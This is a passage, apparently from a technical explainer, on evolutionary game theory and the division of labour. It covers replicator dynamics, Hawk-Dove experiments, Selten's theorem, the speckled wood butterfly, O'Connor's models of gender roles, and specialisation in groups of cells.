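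| Defector against cooperator | Two cooperators | Two defectors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Everyone soon defects |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Cooperators and defectors coexist in a repeating pattern |
| 1.61 | 1.01 | 0.01 | Each type keeps invading the other's territory |

A cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 in each case. Cooperators can survive in clusters because those inside meet mostly each other, and defectors exploit only those at the edge. When agents meet at random, clusters cannot form and defection takes over.

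Such results depend on details of the model. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, warn that updating all agents at the same time can give spurious results. They also recommend grids of 200 to 1,600 agents per side, so that a strategy does not die out by chance. Even the smallest such grid has 40,000 agents, so the results are a poor guide to teams of five or ten. There are also no separate neighbourhoods in a team if all its members work with each other.

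Even in a small team, who interacts with whom can affect the equilibrium. Suppose ten agents sit in a ring and each plays the two-task game only with its two neighbours. If A-doers and B-doers alternate, every neighbouring pair splits the tasks, the A-doers earn 5 and the B-doers earn 3. No agent gains by switching alone. The stable share of A-doers is now 50 per cent instead of 60, and the average payoff is 4 instead of 2.6. Five agents cannot alternate perfectly, but three A-doers and two B-doers can be seated so that only one neighbouring pair does the same task.

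This arrangement lasts only if agents work out what they would earn by switching. If they copy their most successful neighbour instead, all the B-doers in the ring of ten will see A-doers earning 5 and change to A. Everyone then earns 1. An agent who switched back to B would earn 3, but there are no B-doers left to copy.

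## How labels turn a mixture of roles into assigned roles

In the ring of ten agents, the seating raised the average payoff from 2.6 to 4 because every agent's neighbours did the other task. A large population can reach the same average without a seating plan or any change in the payoffs if the agents belong to separate groups, or if the two agents in each pair can see some difference between them.

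### Two populations instead of one

Suppose that two large populations play the two-task game and that every encounter pairs a member of one with a member of the other, as when buyers meet sellers. A share *x* of the first population and a share *y* of the second do A. Agents copy only members of their own population. In the first population, A earns 3 − 5*y* more than B, because the partners all come from the second. The replicator equations are therefore

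- d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(3 − 5*y*),
- d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(3 − 5*x*).

Both populations are still in equilibrium when 60 per cent of each do A, but this equilibrium is no longer stable. In a single population, if too many members do A, the payoff to A falls in that same population, so the surplus disappears. With two populations, a surplus in the first lowers the payoff to A in the second. Members of the second population then switch to B, which makes A more attractive in the first, and the surplus grows.

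Let *u* and *v* be small deviations of the two shares from 0.6. Then *u* changes at the rate −1.2*v*, and *v* at the rate −1.2*u*. The sum *u* + *v* therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.2, while the difference *u* − *v* grows at a rate of 1.2. These rates, −1.2 and +1.2, are the eigenvalues of the rest point, which is a saddle because it attracts in one direction and repels in another. If both populations deviate by exactly the same amount, they return together, as a single population would, but any small difference between them doubles about every 0.58 units of time.

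The population that starts with the larger share of A-doers ends up doing only A, and the other ends up doing only B. This is because the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*) grows at the rate 3 − 5*y*, and that of *y*/(1 − *y*) at the rate 3 − 5*x*. The gap between the two logarithms therefore grows at the rate 5(*x* − *y*), so it always widens. If the shares start at 61 and 59 per cent, after about 4.2 units of time they are 99 per cent and less than 5 per cent.

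These full specialisations are strict equilibria and therefore asymptotically stable. Everyone earns more than the 2.6 they would get in the mixture, although one population gets 5 and the other only 3.

### Groups that also meet among themselves

Few groups deal only with outsiders. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, gave encounters with the other population a weight *κ* and encounters within one's own population a weight 1 − *κ*. Agents use the same action in both kinds of encounter. In the two-task game, A's advantage in the first population then becomes 3 − 5[(1 − *κ*)*x* + *κy*], and the outcome depends on *κ*:

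| Weight on the other population | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 60 per cent of each population do A |
| Between 0.5 and 0.6 | One population does only A, and a minority of the other also does A |
| Above 0.6 | One population does only A, the other only B |

In the middle range, the minority shrinks from 20 per cent to nothing as *κ* rises.

If two equally large groups meet at random, *κ* is exactly 0.5. Only the total number of agents who do A then matters, and the two groups can divide the 60 per cent between them in any proportion. Group membership therefore affects behaviour only if agents meet mostly outsiders or treat outsiders differently from members of their own group.

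### Hawks and Doves in the laboratory

In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) used students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to test how play differs between one population and two. In their Hawk–Dove game, a Hawk earned 0 against a Hawk and 15 against a Dove, while a Dove earned 3 against a Hawk and 9 against a Dove. A single population should settle at two thirds Hawk. With two populations, one should become all Hawks, who earn 15 each, and the other all Doves, who earn 3 each.

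Seven of the eight sessions had twelve students and one had ten. Each session consisted of 20 two-minute periods. Students could switch actions at any time, and their earnings accumulated continuously. The experimenters had secretly divided the students into two groups. For half the session each student played against everyone else, and for the other half only against the other group. Nobody told the students which arrangement applied, and the payoff table and the screen stayed the same. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from how students responded to their earnings.

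| At the end of a period | Everyone plays everyone | Play only across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in Hawk share between the groups | 23 percentage points | 60 percentage points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 55 per cent | 77 per cent |

Chance alone would produce a gap of about 21 points in a single population, so the 23-point gap is not evidence of specialisation. The overall share of Hawks reached two thirds within seconds under both arrangements. It stayed there when everyone played everyone, but fell to about midway between two thirds and one half when students played only across groups.

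Which group became the Hawks depended partly on the students' initial actions, which the computer assigned at random at the beginning of each period. Sometimes one group started above two thirds Hawk and the other below. In these cases, if the group that started with more Hawks had also ended the previous period with more, it did so again about 90 per cent of the time. If the other group had ended the previous period with more Hawks, each group was about equally likely to end up with more this time. The replicator equations predict that the initial actions matter, but they have no term for memory of earlier periods, which evidently mattered too.

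Benndorf and colleagues used the same payoffs with 144 participants in Düsseldorf, in sessions with two groups of twelve, and varied *κ*. In this game the thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3. They measured separation as the difference between the groups' Hawk shares in the last 60 of 210 seconds:

| *κ* | Predicted separation | Observed separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
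| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in the sixth |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The theory predicts behaviour well at both ends of the range of *κ* but poorly in the middle. Separation at *κ* = 1 was much greater in Düsseldorf than in California, and it is not clear why. The Düsseldorf experiment had longer periods and larger groups, and its participants also saw separate payoff tables for their own group and the other group.

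In both experiments, the Doves were less consistent than the Hawks. This fits the payoffs, since a Hawk facing Doves loses 6 by switching and a Dove facing Hawks loses only 3. Benndorf and colleagues suspect that some Doves also accepted a loss in the hope of pushing their group towards the better-paid role. At *κ* = 0.8 the groups did sometimes exchange roles during a period.

Random errors could explain part of the shortfall. In *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017) showed that a model with noisy choices predicts both incomplete separation and a Hawk share below two thirds in the mixed cases, and they found both in their data. In a later experiment with 48 games of this kind, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) found that play ended further from the predicted state when the eigenvalues there were small, meaning the pull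 towards it was weak.

### A label inside one population

These experiments created two populations by controlling who played whom. Most encounters between animals or people have no such control, but the two parties usually differ in some visible way, such as which of them arrived first. Each individual is sometimes first and sometimes second, so there is only one population, but a strategy can now assign a different task to each position.

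Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, showed that this is enough to overturn a mixed ESS. In the two-task game, residents do A with probability 3/5 whether they arrive first or second. A mutant could instead do A when it arrives first and B when it arrives second.

- Against residents, both types earn 2.6.
- Against a mutant, a resident earns 3.8 when it arrives first and 1.8 when it arrives second, or 2.8 on average.
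- Against a mutant, another mutant earns 5 when it arrives first and 3 when it arrives second, or 4 on average.

The residents now fail the stability condition, even though the payoff table has not changed. The mutants spread slowly at first because they gain only when they meet each other. If 1 per cent of the population follows the rule at the start, half will follow it after about 85 units of time.

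When followers of this rule meet followers of the reverse rule, both agents do the same task and earn only 1.5 on average, so whichever rule is more common takes over.

In Hawk–Dove, the Bourgeois strategy is to fight as the owner of a territory and give way as an intruder. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 6, Bourgeois is an ESS. It earns 1 against itself, while Dove earns 0.5 against it and Hawk earns 0. The reverse rule, that owners give way to intruders, is also an ESS. The lecture notes *Evolution and the theory of games* mention a possible case of this reverse rule that Maynard Smith found in a social spider. A spider driven from its hole darts into a neighbour's web, the neighbour darts into the next one, and a series of evictions follows.

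Maynard Smith and Parker did not think that animals use arbitrary labels, because any actual difference between two contestants probably has some effect on what they stand to gain or on who would win a fight. They argued that a difference can settle a contest even if its effect is tiny.

When the label does reveal strength, the rule that the weaker animal gives way has an obvious advantage, but the opposite rule can still be stable. With the payoffs above, the stronger animal will keep giving way as long as it would win less than three quarters of fights, because most challenges would meet an opponent ready to fight. Maynard Smith and Parker considered this opposite rule unlikely to arise. They showed that in contests of persistence where one side has more to gain, a population that ignores the difference will evolve towards letting that side win.

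In a population that follows the arrival rule, an agent that ignores the label and always does A gets an average payoff of 3. The rule is therefore stable only if checking who arrived first reduces an agent's payoff by less than 1 per encounter. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, found that a rule about who gives way is stable only if the fight it avoids would be damaging enough. But if animals never fight, selection has little chance to keep them ready to fight.

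### Selten's theorem

Under the arrival rule, a player's role fully determines its action, so players never randomize. Selten proved in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978; published in a journal in 1980) that every ESS has this property if opponents always hold different roles. The lecture notes give a short proof for two roles.

Let (*p*, *q*) be the strategy that plays *p* in role 1 and *q* in role 2. Suppose it is an ESS, but some other behaviour *q*′ earns just as much as *q* in role 2 against *p*. Now consider mutants that play (*p*, *q*′).

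1. Against residents, mutants earn the same as residents do. They behave differently only in role 2, where *q*′ is as good as *q*.
2. When two mutants meet, only one of them is in role 2. It plays *q*′ against *p*, which earns as much as *q* would. The mutant in role 1 does exactly what a resident would do in its place.
3. Residents therefore earn the same against mutants as mutants earn against each other, whereas the stability condition requires residents to earn more.

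This contradiction shows that no such *q*′ exists, and the same argument applies to role 1. An ESS must therefore be a strict equilibrium. At equilibrium, a mixed strategy earns the same payoff as each pure strategy it contains, so the ESS must be pure. Conversely, any strict equilibrium is an ESS.

Mixed strategies survive in games without roles because mutants that deviate from the mixture do badly against each other. In games with roles, a mutant that changes its behaviour only in role 2 never faces that same change in an opponent, because its opponent is then always in role 1. This disadvantage therefore doesn't stop the mutation from spreading.

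The proof requires that the two agents never hold the same role, that both know their roles for certain, and that an agent's strategy does not affect how often it gets each role. If two agents can meet in the same role, nothing distinguishes them in those encounters, and randomising can be stable there.

### Correlated equilibrium

A label coordinates agents by signalling to each one what to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. A device, such as a traffic light, picks a combination of actions at random and signals to each player only their own action. The probabilities of the combinations form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring their instruction while the others follow theirs.

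In a Nash equilibrium each player randomises separately, so under the two-task mixture both agents do the same task 52 per cent of the time. If the order of arrival assigns the tasks instead, the agents always get different tasks, and each is equally likely to get A or B. Each agent can tell from its own instruction that its partner will do the other task, so switching would lower its payoff.

Every ESS under Selten's conditions is a correlated equilibrium of the original game in which the label is the device and obeying is strictly better than disobeying. Conversely, if a device treats both players alike and obeying it is strictly better, then obeying is an ESS in a population whose members receive its instructions as labels. Evolution can therefore produce a correlated equilibrium without anyone designing the device or agreeing to use it.

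The device still works if agents sometimes misread their positions. Suppose each agent does so independently with probability *e*. Both agents then do A in a share *e*(1 − *e*) of encounters, and both do B equally often. Obeying remains the best choice as long as this share is below 20 per cent, which requires *e* to be below about 28 per cent. When *e* is 10 per cent, the average payoff is 3.55, still well above 2.6. Pairs will sometimes clash, however, and Maynard Smith and Parker likewise concluded that serious fights occur when contestants have imperfect information about their roles.

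### The speckled wood butterfly

The best-known field test of the Bourgeois strategy began by accident. In the summer of 1976, Nick Davies had just finished a doctorate on pied wagtails at Oxford and was living in Wytham Woods. Male speckled wood butterflies there occupied patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they waited for females. When another male came down from the canopy, the two flew upwards in a brief spiral and the intruder left. Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, interviewed Davies about the experiments that followed:

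- When Davies removed an owner, a newcomer always settled in the empty patch, so the males in the canopy did want territories.
- When Davies released the old owner after a newcomer had settled, the newcomer won every time. Some old owners had held the patch for hours and the newcomers for only a few minutes.
- When Davies released owners onto empty patches, they quickly took them back, which suggested that time in the net had not harmed them.
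- In five cases, Davies managed to slip a second male into an occupied patch without the owner noticing. When the two met, they fought for much longer than usual.

This looked like a rule based purely on ownership. The five long fights also fit the exception to Selten's theorem, because both males were in the role of owner, so the label did not distinguish them.

Later work contradicted most of this account. *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (Wickman and Wiklund, 1983) describes filmed contests that averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days, compared with the few seconds Davies had seen. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) cites field observations in which an owner that left for a while usually won the patch back from the male that had moved in. In an outdoor cage, males also persisted longer if they had recently met females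 near the territory.

Some biologists suggested that the warmer male wins, since an owner basks in the sun while a captured male cools in the net. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested both explanations in two populations and rejected them. Their results suggested that aggressive males win territories, and that winning makes them more likely to win again. Owners would then usually win because the better fighters had become owners.

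Davies still thinks the intruders he watched gave up quickly because patches were plentiful and another would soon be free. But the patches have considerable value. *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* (Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues, 2007) found that in an enclosure with one sunlit patch, the resident mated about twice as often as the other male.

Davies identified the butterflies by coloured pen spots on their wings. The colour may also have affected who won, and he regretted never checking whether it did. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that small artificial ornaments can change the result. In an experiment described in *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, males with a red dot won most of their contests against males with a green dot.

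Davies now believes that he accepted the arbitrary rule too quickly and that real differences in fighting ability usually settle such contests. One reason is that "intruder wins" is equally stable in the model, and under that rule no butterfly would ever keep a territory. Leimar and McNamara agree that owners usually win because they are stronger or value the territory more. The mathematics still holds, since a label can settle contests whether or not it is arbitrary, but the speckled wood butterfly no longer provides evidence that animals use arbitrary labels.

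### Gender as a label

Arbitrary labels are more plausible among people, who can learn from others which tasks belong to whom. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor's *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) applies this idea to the division of labour between men and women, partly to explain why their rewards differ. A household in which both partners plough and nobody cooks does badly, so the partners face a complementary game. Gender is visible and lasting, so both partners can use it to predict who will do what.

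In earlier economic models, men and women acquire complementary skills in order to marry well. O'Connor, in *Evolving a Gendered Division of Labor*, objects that these models require people to make complicated decisions early in life, which every generation has to work out again. In her alternative, people copy successful members of their own gender. If all interactions are between a man and a woman, this is the two-population model, and it leads to full specialisation from almost any starting point. The pattern persists because each generation learns from the last.

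The model also helps explain why some tasks are more closely tied to one gender than others. Across cultures, men do nearly all big-game hunting and women do nearly all the care of small infants, while either may make rope. O'Connor accounts for this by allowing average physical differences to affect the payoffs. If members of the first population earn 1 extra whenever they do A in the two-task game, that population ends up doing A from about two thirds of all possible starting states instead of half. If they earn more than 2 extra, it always does. An arrangement can be common across societies without being the only one possible. This explanation does not require men and women to have evolved different preferences for tasks, as the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out.

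O'Connor goes further and argues that gender exists because it helps people divide labour. In a review of *The Origins of Unfairness*, Watkins and Smead (2020) object that her models already assume the two types whose existence she wants to explain, because people must recognise the types before they can copy members of their own. They also ask why there should be two types rather than three or more.

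The two-task game illustrates this reasoning. Suppose that people meet at random, that pairs of different types split the tasks, and that pairs of the same type use the 60 per cent mixture. With two equally common types, half of all encounters are between different types and the average payoff is 3.3. With three equally common types, the proportion rises to two thirds and the average to 3.53. A feature such as exact height, which differs between any two people, would let every pair split the tasks, raising the average to 4.

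Watkins and Smead ran simulations with a similar game, in which everyone could imitate everyone else. Some strategies were based on two genders and others on three equally common eye colours. In 1,000 runs from random starting populations, 38.9 per cent ended with a division by gender and 61.1 per cent with a division by eye colour. When they added a strategy based on height, the figures were 29.6 per cent for gender, 45 per cent for eye colour and 25.3 per cent for height.

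Height came last even though it gave the highest average payoff, so these percentages do not measure efficiency alone. Height probably came last because the simulation had only one strategy for it but two each for gender and eye colour, which gave height a smaller share of the population at the start. This also weakens the comparison between two types and three, although both of those had the same number of strategies.

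The advantage of three types depends on people meeting at random. If every household consists of a man and a woman, two types are enough for every household to split the tasks. O'Connor relies on such households, and on the fact that people already pay attention to sex because of reproduction. Watkins and Smead reply that many primates reproduce without forming households, and that if people already distinguish the sexes, the distinction did not arise from the need to divide labour. Their objection undermines the claim that gender arose to divide labour, but not O'Connor's explanation of why men and women take different tasks.

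## When specialists replace generalists

In the two-task game, an agent that spends a share *y* of its effort on A and the rest on B earns the weighted average of the two tasks' payoffs, so neither specialists nor generalists have an advantage. Labels such as order of arrival settle who does which task, but they do not make agents better suited to it. One type gains an advantage when dividing effort itself raises or lowers an agent's payoff. It can lower the payoff, for example, because moving between tasks takes time or because the tasks interfere with each other.

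### How a population splits

Adaptive dynamics is the standard method for studying the evolution of continuous traits such as a share of effort. It assumes a very large population in which nearly everyone (the residents) has the same trait value *x*. Mutants with a slightly different value *y* appear so rarely that one usually dies out or takes over before the next arrives. A mutant's invasion fitness *s*(*y*, *x*) is its growth rate under the replicator equation while it is rare, which equals its payoff among residents minus the residents' payoff. The selection gradient *D*(*x*) is the slope of *s* with respect to *y* at *y* = *x*, and its sign gives the direction in which the population evolves.

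Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*, classified the places where this movement can stop:

- At a **singular point** *x*\*, the selection gradient is zero.
- A singular point is **convergence stable** if selection leads towards it from both sides.
- It **resists invasion** if all nearby mutants do worse than the residents, so that *s*(*y*, *x*\*) has a maximum at *y* = *x*\*.
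- It is a **branching point** if it is convergence stable but nearby mutants on both sides do better than the residents.

A population can therefore evolve towards a state in which its members have the worst trait value in the neighbourhood. In the two-task game, suppose that dividing effort costs an agent *k*·*y*(1 − *y*), which is zero for specialists and highest for an even split. Then

*D*(*x*) = 3 − 5*x* − *k*(1 − 2*x*),

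and the singular point is *x*\* = (3 − *k*)/(5 − 2*k*). In a population at this point, a mutant earns exactly *k*(*y* − *x*\*)² more than the residents. The outcome depends on *k*:

| Cost of dividing effort | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Negative (variety helps) | Generalists at *x*\* resist every mutant |
| Zero | Generalists and specialists tie |
| Between 0 and 2 | The population reaches *x*\* and splits into specialists |
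| 2 or more | The whole population moves to a single task |

With *k* = 1, selection first leads everyone to put two thirds of their effort into A, which earns them 2.22 each. In that population, a mutant doing only A would earn 2.33, and one doing only B would earn 2.67. The population splits into two groups, which move apart until 60 per cent do only A and 40 per cent do only B. Everyone then earns 2.6, while an agent that divided its effort evenly would earn 2.35.

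A larger penalty for dividing effort can prevent the split. With *k* = 2.2, the whole population comes to specialise in A, and everyone earns 1. A full B specialist would earn 3, but a mutant that spends less than about 9 per cent of its effort on B does worse than the residents, because the penalty exceeds its gain. The population therefore stays specialised in A only if mutations are small.

The original ESS definition did not need to separate convergence from resistance to invasion. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* points out that the definition's requirement *u*(*x*, *y*) > *u*(*y*, *y*) contains a form of convergence, since it means that *x* can invade a population using *y*. Only when biologists studied continuous traits with nonlinear payoffs did they find that a strategy could have one property without the other.

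Adaptive dynamics can give wrong predictions for small populations. In simulations of a public goods game with two evolving traits, *Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games* found a population size below which a predicted split often failed to occur or one of the types died out. The method can also miss specialists that would survive if they were already present. *The transition from evolutionary stability to branching* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Landi, 2016) showed that the state a population reaches by branching can be viable even while generalists still resist invasion. Small mutations cannot turn the generalist population into specialists until conditions change, and the shift is then abrupt.

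### When individuals share a job

Vásárhelyi, Meszéna and Scheuring (2015), in *Evolution of heritable behavioural differences in a model of social division*, asked whether cooperation could make individuals specialise for life. Members of a large population meet in random groups to do a job with two parts, A and B, and the group's benefit is greatest when half its members do each. Individuals inherit a probability *q* of choosing A and a cost *c*_A of doing it. Those who are cheaper at A are more expensive at B, because

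*c*_A^*α* + *c*_B^*α* = *k*^*α*.

Here *k* is the highest possible cost of a task, and *α* determines how high a generalist's costs are. If *k* = 1, an individual equally good at both parts has a cost of 0.25 for each when *α* = 0.5, and 0.63 when *α* = 1.5. A full specialist has a cost of 0 for its own part and 1 for the other.

Selection acts on individuals in this model, so a trait spreads if its bearers get a higher payoff than other members of the population, regardless of its effect on their groups' total output. Generalists who choose each part half the time can always be invaded. A mutant that does A slightly more often gains nothing from that change alone, but if it is also slightly more efficient at A, the two changes reinforce each other.

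The population must first reach the generalist point, however. Selection reliably leads there only if *α* is below 1 and

*k* < *g*·2^(1/*α*)·(1 − *α*)/4,

where *g* measures how fast the advantage of doing A falls as A becomes more common. Specialists therefore emerge most reliably when being a generalist is fairly cheap. As in the two-task game with *k* = 2.2, if divided effort costs too much, the whole population can move to one task before it has a chance to split.

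Vásárhelyi and colleagues checked this with simulations of 1,000 individuals in groups of seven. Specialists emerged roughly where the analysis predicted, and occasionally elsewhere. Specialists emerged under a wider range of costs when half the benefit went to the members who did A and half to those who did B than when all members shared the benefit equally. Splitting the benefit by task gave each member who did the scarcer task a larger share.

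The way groups share benefits also affects whether B can spread in a population that does only A. With the benefit function from the simulations, a lone B-doer in a group of seven gains only 0.019 under equal sharing, so even a moderate cost of doing B outweighs the gain. If half the benefit goes to those who did B, the lone B-doer gains 0.97. In one set of equal-sharing simulations, with *k* = 0.25 and *α* = 0.15, only populations that started with less than about 1.5 per cent or more than about 98 per cent of choices going to A were predicted to end up doing a single task. The simulated boundaries were close to these.

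Group size can matter too. In the model by Chen, García and Meyer (2017), in *Social learning in a simple task allocation game*, members of an insect colony divide their effort between cooling the nest and foraging. They share the benefit of both tasks but pay their own costs, and each additional unit of foraging costs a member less than the one before. If members spend a share *x*\* of their effort on cooling at the singular point, the colony splits into specialists when

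(8*b*/*n*²)(3*x*\* − 2) + 2 > 0,

where *n* is the group size and *b* the reward from foraging. The 2 comes from the falling cost of foraging and favours specialists. The other term comes from the shared benefit, and it favours generalists as long as *x*\* is below two thirds.

The same payoffs give the condition for convergence, (8*b*/*n*)(3*x*\* − 2) + 2 < 0. The benefit term is divided by *n* here and by *n*² in the condition for a split. In a large group, one member's choice barely changes the shared benefit, so the benefit can keep the average at *x*\* without keeping each individual there. With *b* = 20 and *n* = 10, the colony splits if a unit of cooling costs 1.16, but stays a colony of generalists if it costs 2.96.

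These conditions assume that agents copy successful members of the colony. When Chen and colleagues simulated agents that learned only from their own experience, specialists emerged across a wide range of costs. When successful agents signalled to recruit others to their tasks, generalists usually emerged. The payoffs alone therefore do not predict how far agents will specialise.

### Specialists and generalists together

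Specialists need not replace generalists completely. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* (Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube, 2025) models animals choosing between a constant food source and a variable one. Suppose that the constant source holds one unit of food per member of the population, while the variable source holds half a unit per member in bad times and two in good times. Animals at the same source share its food equally, and finding out the state of the variable source takes almost no effort.

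In the only ESS, one third of the population always goes to the constant source, one third always goes to the variable one, and one third checks first and chooses accordingly. Every animal gets 1.5 units in bad times and 3 in good times. Checking is useful only while enough animals don't check, because additional checkers would crowd into whichever source was better and lose their advantage.

In the laboratory, the invertase-producing yeast described earlier has an advantage when it is rare. This frequency dependence supports the idea that scarcity can protect a type, but it does not show that generalists evolved into specialists. A direct test would start with generalists and see whether specialists for each task invaded when rare.

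### Groups of identical cells

Selection on individuals can also produce a split that lowers everyone's payoff. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* describes a game in which two agents both receive a benefit *B*(*z*) that depends on their total investment *z*, and each incurs a cost *C*(*y*) for its own investment *y*. Suppose *B*(*z*) = 6*z* − 1.5*z*² and *C*(*y*) = 5*y* − 2*y*², with each agent investing between 0 and 1. Selection leads everyone to invest 0.5 and receive a payoff of 2.5. A mutant that invests either nothing or the maximum then gets 2.625, so the population splits into equal numbers of free-riders and full investors, who all end up with only 2.25.

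In groups of genetically identical cells, a mutation instead spreads if it raises the total output of the groups that carry it, even if some of their cells leave no offspring. A group's pattern of behaviour is then stable if no small change to it would increase the group's output. The cells' roles need not have equal payoffs, and no cell gains by switching from a common role to a rare one.

*The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* (Cooper, Frost and colleagues, 2021) examines when such groups should divide into helpers and reproductives. Each cell invests an amount *z* in cooperation. A higher *z* improves survival in the group but reduces the cell's own fecundity, and the cell's fitness is its survival multiplied by its fecundity. Initially every cell invests *z*\*, the best level if all must invest the same.

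A mutation then changes the investment of some cells, the future helpers, by Δₕ and that of the others, the future reproductives, by Δᵣ. For small changes, the group's total fitness *W* changes by approximately

*W*ₕΔₕ + *W*ᵣΔᵣ + ½*W*ₕₕΔₕ² + ½*W*ᵣᵣΔᵣ² + *W*ₕᵣΔₕΔᵣ.

The subscripts on *W* denote derivatives. *W*ₕ is the effect of slightly raising the helpers' investment, *W*ₕₕ shows how that effect changes as they invest more, and *W*ₕᵣ shows how it depends on what the reproductives invest. Specialists can evolve by three routes:

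- **Accelerating returns** make *W*ₕₕ or *W*ᵣᵣ positive. Each additional unit of effort on a task then brings more than the last, perhaps because the task has a large set-up cost or does not mix well with another. In cyanobacteria, oxygen from photosynthesis breaks down the enzymes that fix nitrogen.
- **Differences between individuals** make *W*ₕ and *W*ᵣ non-zero. Since *z*\* is the best uniform level, the two effects are equal and opposite. The group therefore gains by shifting cooperation to the cells that can help at a lower cost.
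- **Reciprocal specialisation** occurs when *W*ₕᵣ is negative and large enough to outweigh diminishing returns, which requires *W*ₕₕ*W*ᵣᵣ < *W*ₕᵣ². Helpers invest more and reproductives less, so Δₕ and Δᵣ have opposite signs and the last term is positive. Additional help is worth more when it goes to cells that are putting more into reproduction.

Identical cells can still differ in their positions. Cooper and colleagues considered a branching growth in which cells alternately have two and three neighbours. Each cell keeps part of what it produces and divides the rest equally among its neighbours. If all cells invest the same amount, a cell with three neighbours receives more than twice as much from them as a cell with two. Better-supplied cells lose more by giving up reproduction, so they become the reproductives and the others become helpers. This specialization occurs with any amount of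 sharing, however small.

### How much helpers must share

In a long filament, every cell away from the ends has two neighbours, so position gives none of these cells an advantage. Specialisation then depends on how much cells share. With linear returns, a cell that invests *z* produces *z* units of help and has fecundity 1 − *z*. It shares a fraction *λ* of the help and keeps the rest.

Two neighbouring generalists each invest one half and have fitness ½ × ½ = ¼, for a combined fitness of ½. If helpers and reproductives alternate instead, a helper has no offspring and a reproductive receives *λ*/2 from each neighbour. The reproductive's fitness is then *λ*, which is also the pair's combined fitness. Specialists therefore do better when *λ* is above ½, that is, when helpers give away more than they keep.

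In a well-mixed group of *n* cells, each helper shares with all the others, including other helpers, which cannot use the help to reproduce, so the threshold rises to (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 90 per cent in a group of ten. At this level, a helper benefits an average group member as much as itself. With diminishing returns, helpers in either kind of group must share even more.

The result for well-mixed groups contradicted *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* (Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues, 2020), which had overturned the older view that specialists need accelerating returns, but only for sparse networks, where each cell interacts with few others. In the paper's model, a cell divides its effort between viability and fecundity. Effort *e* yields *e*^*α*, so returns diminish when *α* is below 1. Each cell keeps a fraction 1 − *β* of its viability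 and divides the rest equally among itself and its neighbours.

They compared generalists and alternating specialists in a ring of four cells that share as much as the model allows:

| Returns | Generalists' total output | Specialists' total output |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (*α* = 1) | 1 | 1.33 |
| Diminishing (*α* = 0.9) | 1.15 | 1.33 |

With diminishing returns, the generalists produce more total viability than the specialists (2.14 units versus 2). But each generalist can combine its viability with only about half the maximum fecundity. In the specialist ring, two thirds of the viability reaches cells that devote all their effort to reproduction.

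Yanni and colleagues showed that generalists in a ring lose their advantage when *α* exceeds 3/(4*β*). In a ten-cell network where every link joins a cell from one half of the group to a cell from the other, the threshold falls to 3/(5*β*). In a fully connected group it is 1/*β*, so specialists need accelerating returns. Their simulations of 1,000 groups of ten cells agreed with this pattern. On random networks, specialists did best when connections were few but enough to join most of the group.

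The two models give the same result for the ring. Under linear returns, specialisation in Yanni's ring requires *β* above three quarters, which means each cell gives away more than half its product, as in Cooper's filament. The models differ for well-mixed groups because a cell in Yanni's model always keeps at least as much as it gives any neighbour. It can therefore share at most (*n* − 1)/*n* of its product, and Cooper's specialists must share more than that.

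Some organisms do exceed it. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, stalk cells help other cells disperse but get none of this benefit. A sparse network is thus one way to direct help towards reproductives, but a well-mixed group can also do so if helpers keep little enough of the benefit for themselves.

### Cells that do not know their position

For roles to alternate, each cell must take a different role from its neighbours. In Yanni's simulations, a group inherits a separate investment level for every position, so the cells are coordinated from the start. Cooper and colleagues asked what happens if each cell takes its role at random.

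If half the cells become helpers at random, half of each reproductive's neighbours are helpers on average. With linear returns, a reproductive therefore receives *λ*/2 on average, and since only half the cells reproduce, average fitness is *λ*/4. Generalists average 1/4, so random specialists can at best match them, and only if helpers keep nothing (*λ* = 1). Cooper and colleagues proved that, in any group structure, random specialists can evolve only with accelerating returns.

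Accelerating returns make coordination unnecessary because a specialist produces more regardless of what its neighbours do. If an investment of *z* produces *z*² units of help, the best generalists invest two thirds and have an average fitness of 0.148. Random specialists still have an average fitness of *λ*/4, so they do better than the generalists when *λ* exceeds 0.59.

This makes it less likely that sparse networks alone started the division of labour. In some cyanobacteria, signals between cells determine which ones fix nitrogen, but those signals would have had to evolve before specialists or together with them. Cooper and colleagues think accelerating returns were probably more important in cyanobacteria, because photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation are hard to combine in one cell. A simpler cue, such as a cell's number of neighbours, could have coordinated roles before any dedicated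 signal existed.

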